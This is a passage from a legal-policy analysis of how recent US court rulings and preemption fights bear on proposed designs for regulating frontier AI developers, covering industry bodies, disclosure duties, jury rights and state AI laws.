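In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), FINRA was trying to expel a brokerage through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it, and the firm might have gone out of business in the meantime. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had passed. The court let FINRA's hearing go ahead and did not strike down FINRA as a whole.

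Thomas's design has a similar weakness. If a model that failed the body's tests stayed off the market during the appeals, a start-up could run out of money before any public official looked at the case. Congress could require the supervisor to confirm or lift each block within, say, two weeks, but the supervisor would then need its own experts.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) is more helpful to him. Telephone companies pay into a federal fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private company estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimates to set the charge. The Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because Congress had given the commission enough guidance and the commission made the final decision. The same reasoning should allow Thomas's proposed charge on computing power, especially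 because the statute would set its minimum and maximum.

Courts have disagreed about private enforcement. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled against the private authority that regulates horse racing, because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks. In 2024 the same court accepted the rulemaking but objected that the authority investigated and punished people with too little supervision. Other appeals courts upheld the arrangement, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told lower courts to reconsider the dispute in light of *Consumers' Research*.

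These cases undercut much of Thomas's argument. Thomas accepts that no rule could take effect without the supervisor's approval, and that some courts also want the supervisor to be able to edit rules. Suppose the board proposed a strict limit on models that help with cyberattacks, and the president wanted a weaker one. The president could tell the supervisor to reject the proposal, and could fire its head if they refused. The board could not then put its rule into force, even though it would keep its governors and engineers.

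A private board could still inspect developers and give unwelcome advice, and a president could not fill it with loyalists. This independence is worth having, particularly if the statute lets the board publish its advice, but the board would not make the final decision.

A government-appointed board would be even less protected from the president. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on the SEC's power to dismiss the accounting board's members. After *Slaughter*, the president could fire SEC commissioners who refused to dismiss board members.

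Hadfield and Clark's private regulators face a similar difficulty, since a court might want an official to review each serious penalty they impose. The FRONTIER Act's verification organizations face less legal risk because they would only make recommendations. Trahan's plan would let officials order corrections, which would leave the binding decision with government.

### When a developer can demand a jury

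The SEC accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before one of its own judges and imposed a $300,000 penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury because the penalty was meant to punish him and the accusation closely resembled fraud, which juries have traditionally decided.

The same rule would probably apply if an AI regulator tried to fine a developer for lying about its safety tests. It is less clear whether the rule would apply to a fine for failing to isolate a dangerous test, because *Jarkesy* did not overrule a 1977 case that had allowed officials to fine employers under workplace-safety rules. Those rules created duties that the older law had not recognized. Congress could avoid the uncertainty by making the regulator seek every large fine in federal court.

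A jury trial over a fine would be slow, and the model might be obsolete before the trial began. But an order to stop a dangerous test prevents harm and doesn't punish anyone, so it should not need a jury. *Jarkesy* therefore makes the power to stop a model more important, because a fine may take years to impose. The ruling hardly affects private lawsuits, which juries already decide.

### When a company can refuse to disclose

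The First Amendment protects people and companies from censorship and from some orders to speak. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers include factual, uncontroversial information about fees in their advertisements. Courts are usually stricter when the government makes a company express an opinion.

Two rulings from the federal appeals court covering California show how this could affect AI laws. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), it rejected a requirement to write reports on how online services might expose children to harmful content, even though the law kept those reports confidential. Confidentiality therefore would not automatically protect Hadfield's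 registry.

A duty to report a model's computing power or a break-in should be easier to defend, because these are facts. A duty to describe how a model might spread harmful ideas more closely resembles the reporting duty in *NetChoice*. Safety frameworks fall in between, since they contain both test results and the developer's judgment about acceptable risk. Legislators could reduce the legal risk by asking about specific events and physical harms, and by having inspectors read documents that a company already has.

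Courts have issued few rulings on AI laws themselves. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-generated election material. One problem was that the law required a label on parodies so large that it would have filled the screen of the video at issue. In March 2026 another federal judge refused to suspend a different California law, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, while xAI challenged it. The decision was preliminary, but it gives some support to laws that require factual disclosure.

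### Which designs the rulings favour

| Position | Main legal risk | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Registering models and agents | Compelled speech | Ask for facts, with a clear power to suspend |
| Public regulator | Presidential control | Put the criteria for blocking in the statute |
| Safety plans and standards | Compelled opinions | Inspect existing records and set specific duties |
| Supervised industry body | Private power to block or punish | An official confirms serious decisions first |
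| Competing private regulators | Private power to penalize | Verifiers advise and officials issue orders |
| Liability and insurance | Little new risk | Define the duty of care by statute |
| Existing law and voluntary commitments | Old statutes that may not fit AI | Keep commitments voluntary or pass a new law |

United States courts and federalism leave the most room for liability, although it works less well for the largest harms. Among the designs that apply before harm occurs, the rulings favour a public official who has explicit powers and takes advice from private experts.

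Most of these limits apply only to the federal government. *Slaughter* concerns the president, *Loper Bright* interprets a federal statute, and the constitutional right to a jury in civil cases does not bind state courts. A state could therefore create an AI commission whose members the governor could not easily dismiss, if its constitution allowed it. But the First Amendment applies to states too, and Congress can displace state laws.

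### Attempts to displace state AI laws

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can include a clause in a statute that lists which state laws it overrides. Even without such a clause, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both. But the president cannot cancel a state law by executive order.

A 2025 budget bill in Congress contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, as Broadband Breakfast recounts. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

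The order has not produced a clear legal victory. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. Colorado replaced the Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court ruled. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

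The administration could also argue that a state is unlawfully regulating business in other states. That argument became harder to win in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were outside California. A New York rule for models sold in New York could be defended on similar grounds.

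Political pressure has worked faster than lawsuits. In February 2026 the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill from Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a Utah House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate.

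### From a national ceiling to a national floor

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act would have blocked, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reads this as leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. Bullock warns that courts might read the provision more broadly, because the draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

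Suppose a state forbids companies to offer children a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law is worded as a rule about a service, but if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might decide that it regulates development. Bullock cites a 2012 case in which the Supreme Court judged a similarly worded state law by its effect. Federal law barred states from regulating how slaughterhouses operated, so California had banned the sale of certain meat. The Court held that the sales ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses and struck it down.

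The FRONTIER Act of July was narrower. Section 9(b) would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Act would have kept general laws, rules for users and protections for children, but it would still have prevented much of what Fiefia proposed in Utah.

Trahan's planned revision would displace only weaker state laws, an approach called floor preemption. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. None of the three main bills, as described in early December, would stop states from passing stronger laws, although the FRONTIER Act that she and Obernolte introduced still contains section 9(b).

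A federal floor also creates disputes. If federal law required a full incident report within 72 hours and a state required a short one within 24, a judge would have to decide whether the state law was more protective. Congress could avoid these disputes by letting states add any duty that a company can meet while obeying federal law.

### One national rule or state experiments

Supporters of a single rule argue that companies sell the same model in every state and shouldn't have to meet 50 sets of requirements. Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association, gave the example of state laws that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers also said small businesses might withdraw from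 states where compliance became too difficult.

His association counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of the cost of complying with different state laws.

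Bullock's stronger argument is that only the federal government has the expertise and access to secrets needed to address the most serious risks. The Illinois law requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. He also says xAI can comply with California's law by publishing a cursory safety framework, whereas the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard under the June draft.

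Fiefia agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposes broad preemption because states can act sooner and test different approaches. Congress has already benefited from one state's experiment, since some of the June draft's transparency rules were copied almost word for word from California's. Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress blocked new state laws and then failed to update its own, the country could be left with rules written for the models of 2026.

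The case for a floor is better for frontier developers, because the state laws that bind them are similar and they have the resources to follow the strictest. Schruers's argument is more persuasive for small companies facing contradictory consumer rules, but the frontier bills mostly don't cover them. Alan Butler, who leads EPIC, proposed at the same event that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts.

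### Cases and votes to come

The full text of Trahan's revision and a vote on it in the new House will be the next evidence on preemption. Trump could veto a bill that sets a floor, because the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive AI law within a year. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah's coming session, and its progress will show whether White House opposition can stop it again.

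A judgment in a Justice Department suit against a state AI law would test the administration's theory, unless the state repealed the law first. New York's RAISE Act could become a target once it takes effect in January. A final ruling on California's training-data law would help settle how much a state can make developers disclose. For an industry body, the most important open question is whether a private organization may investigate and punish its members before a public official reviews the case. The Supreme Court could answer it in the horse-racing dispute.
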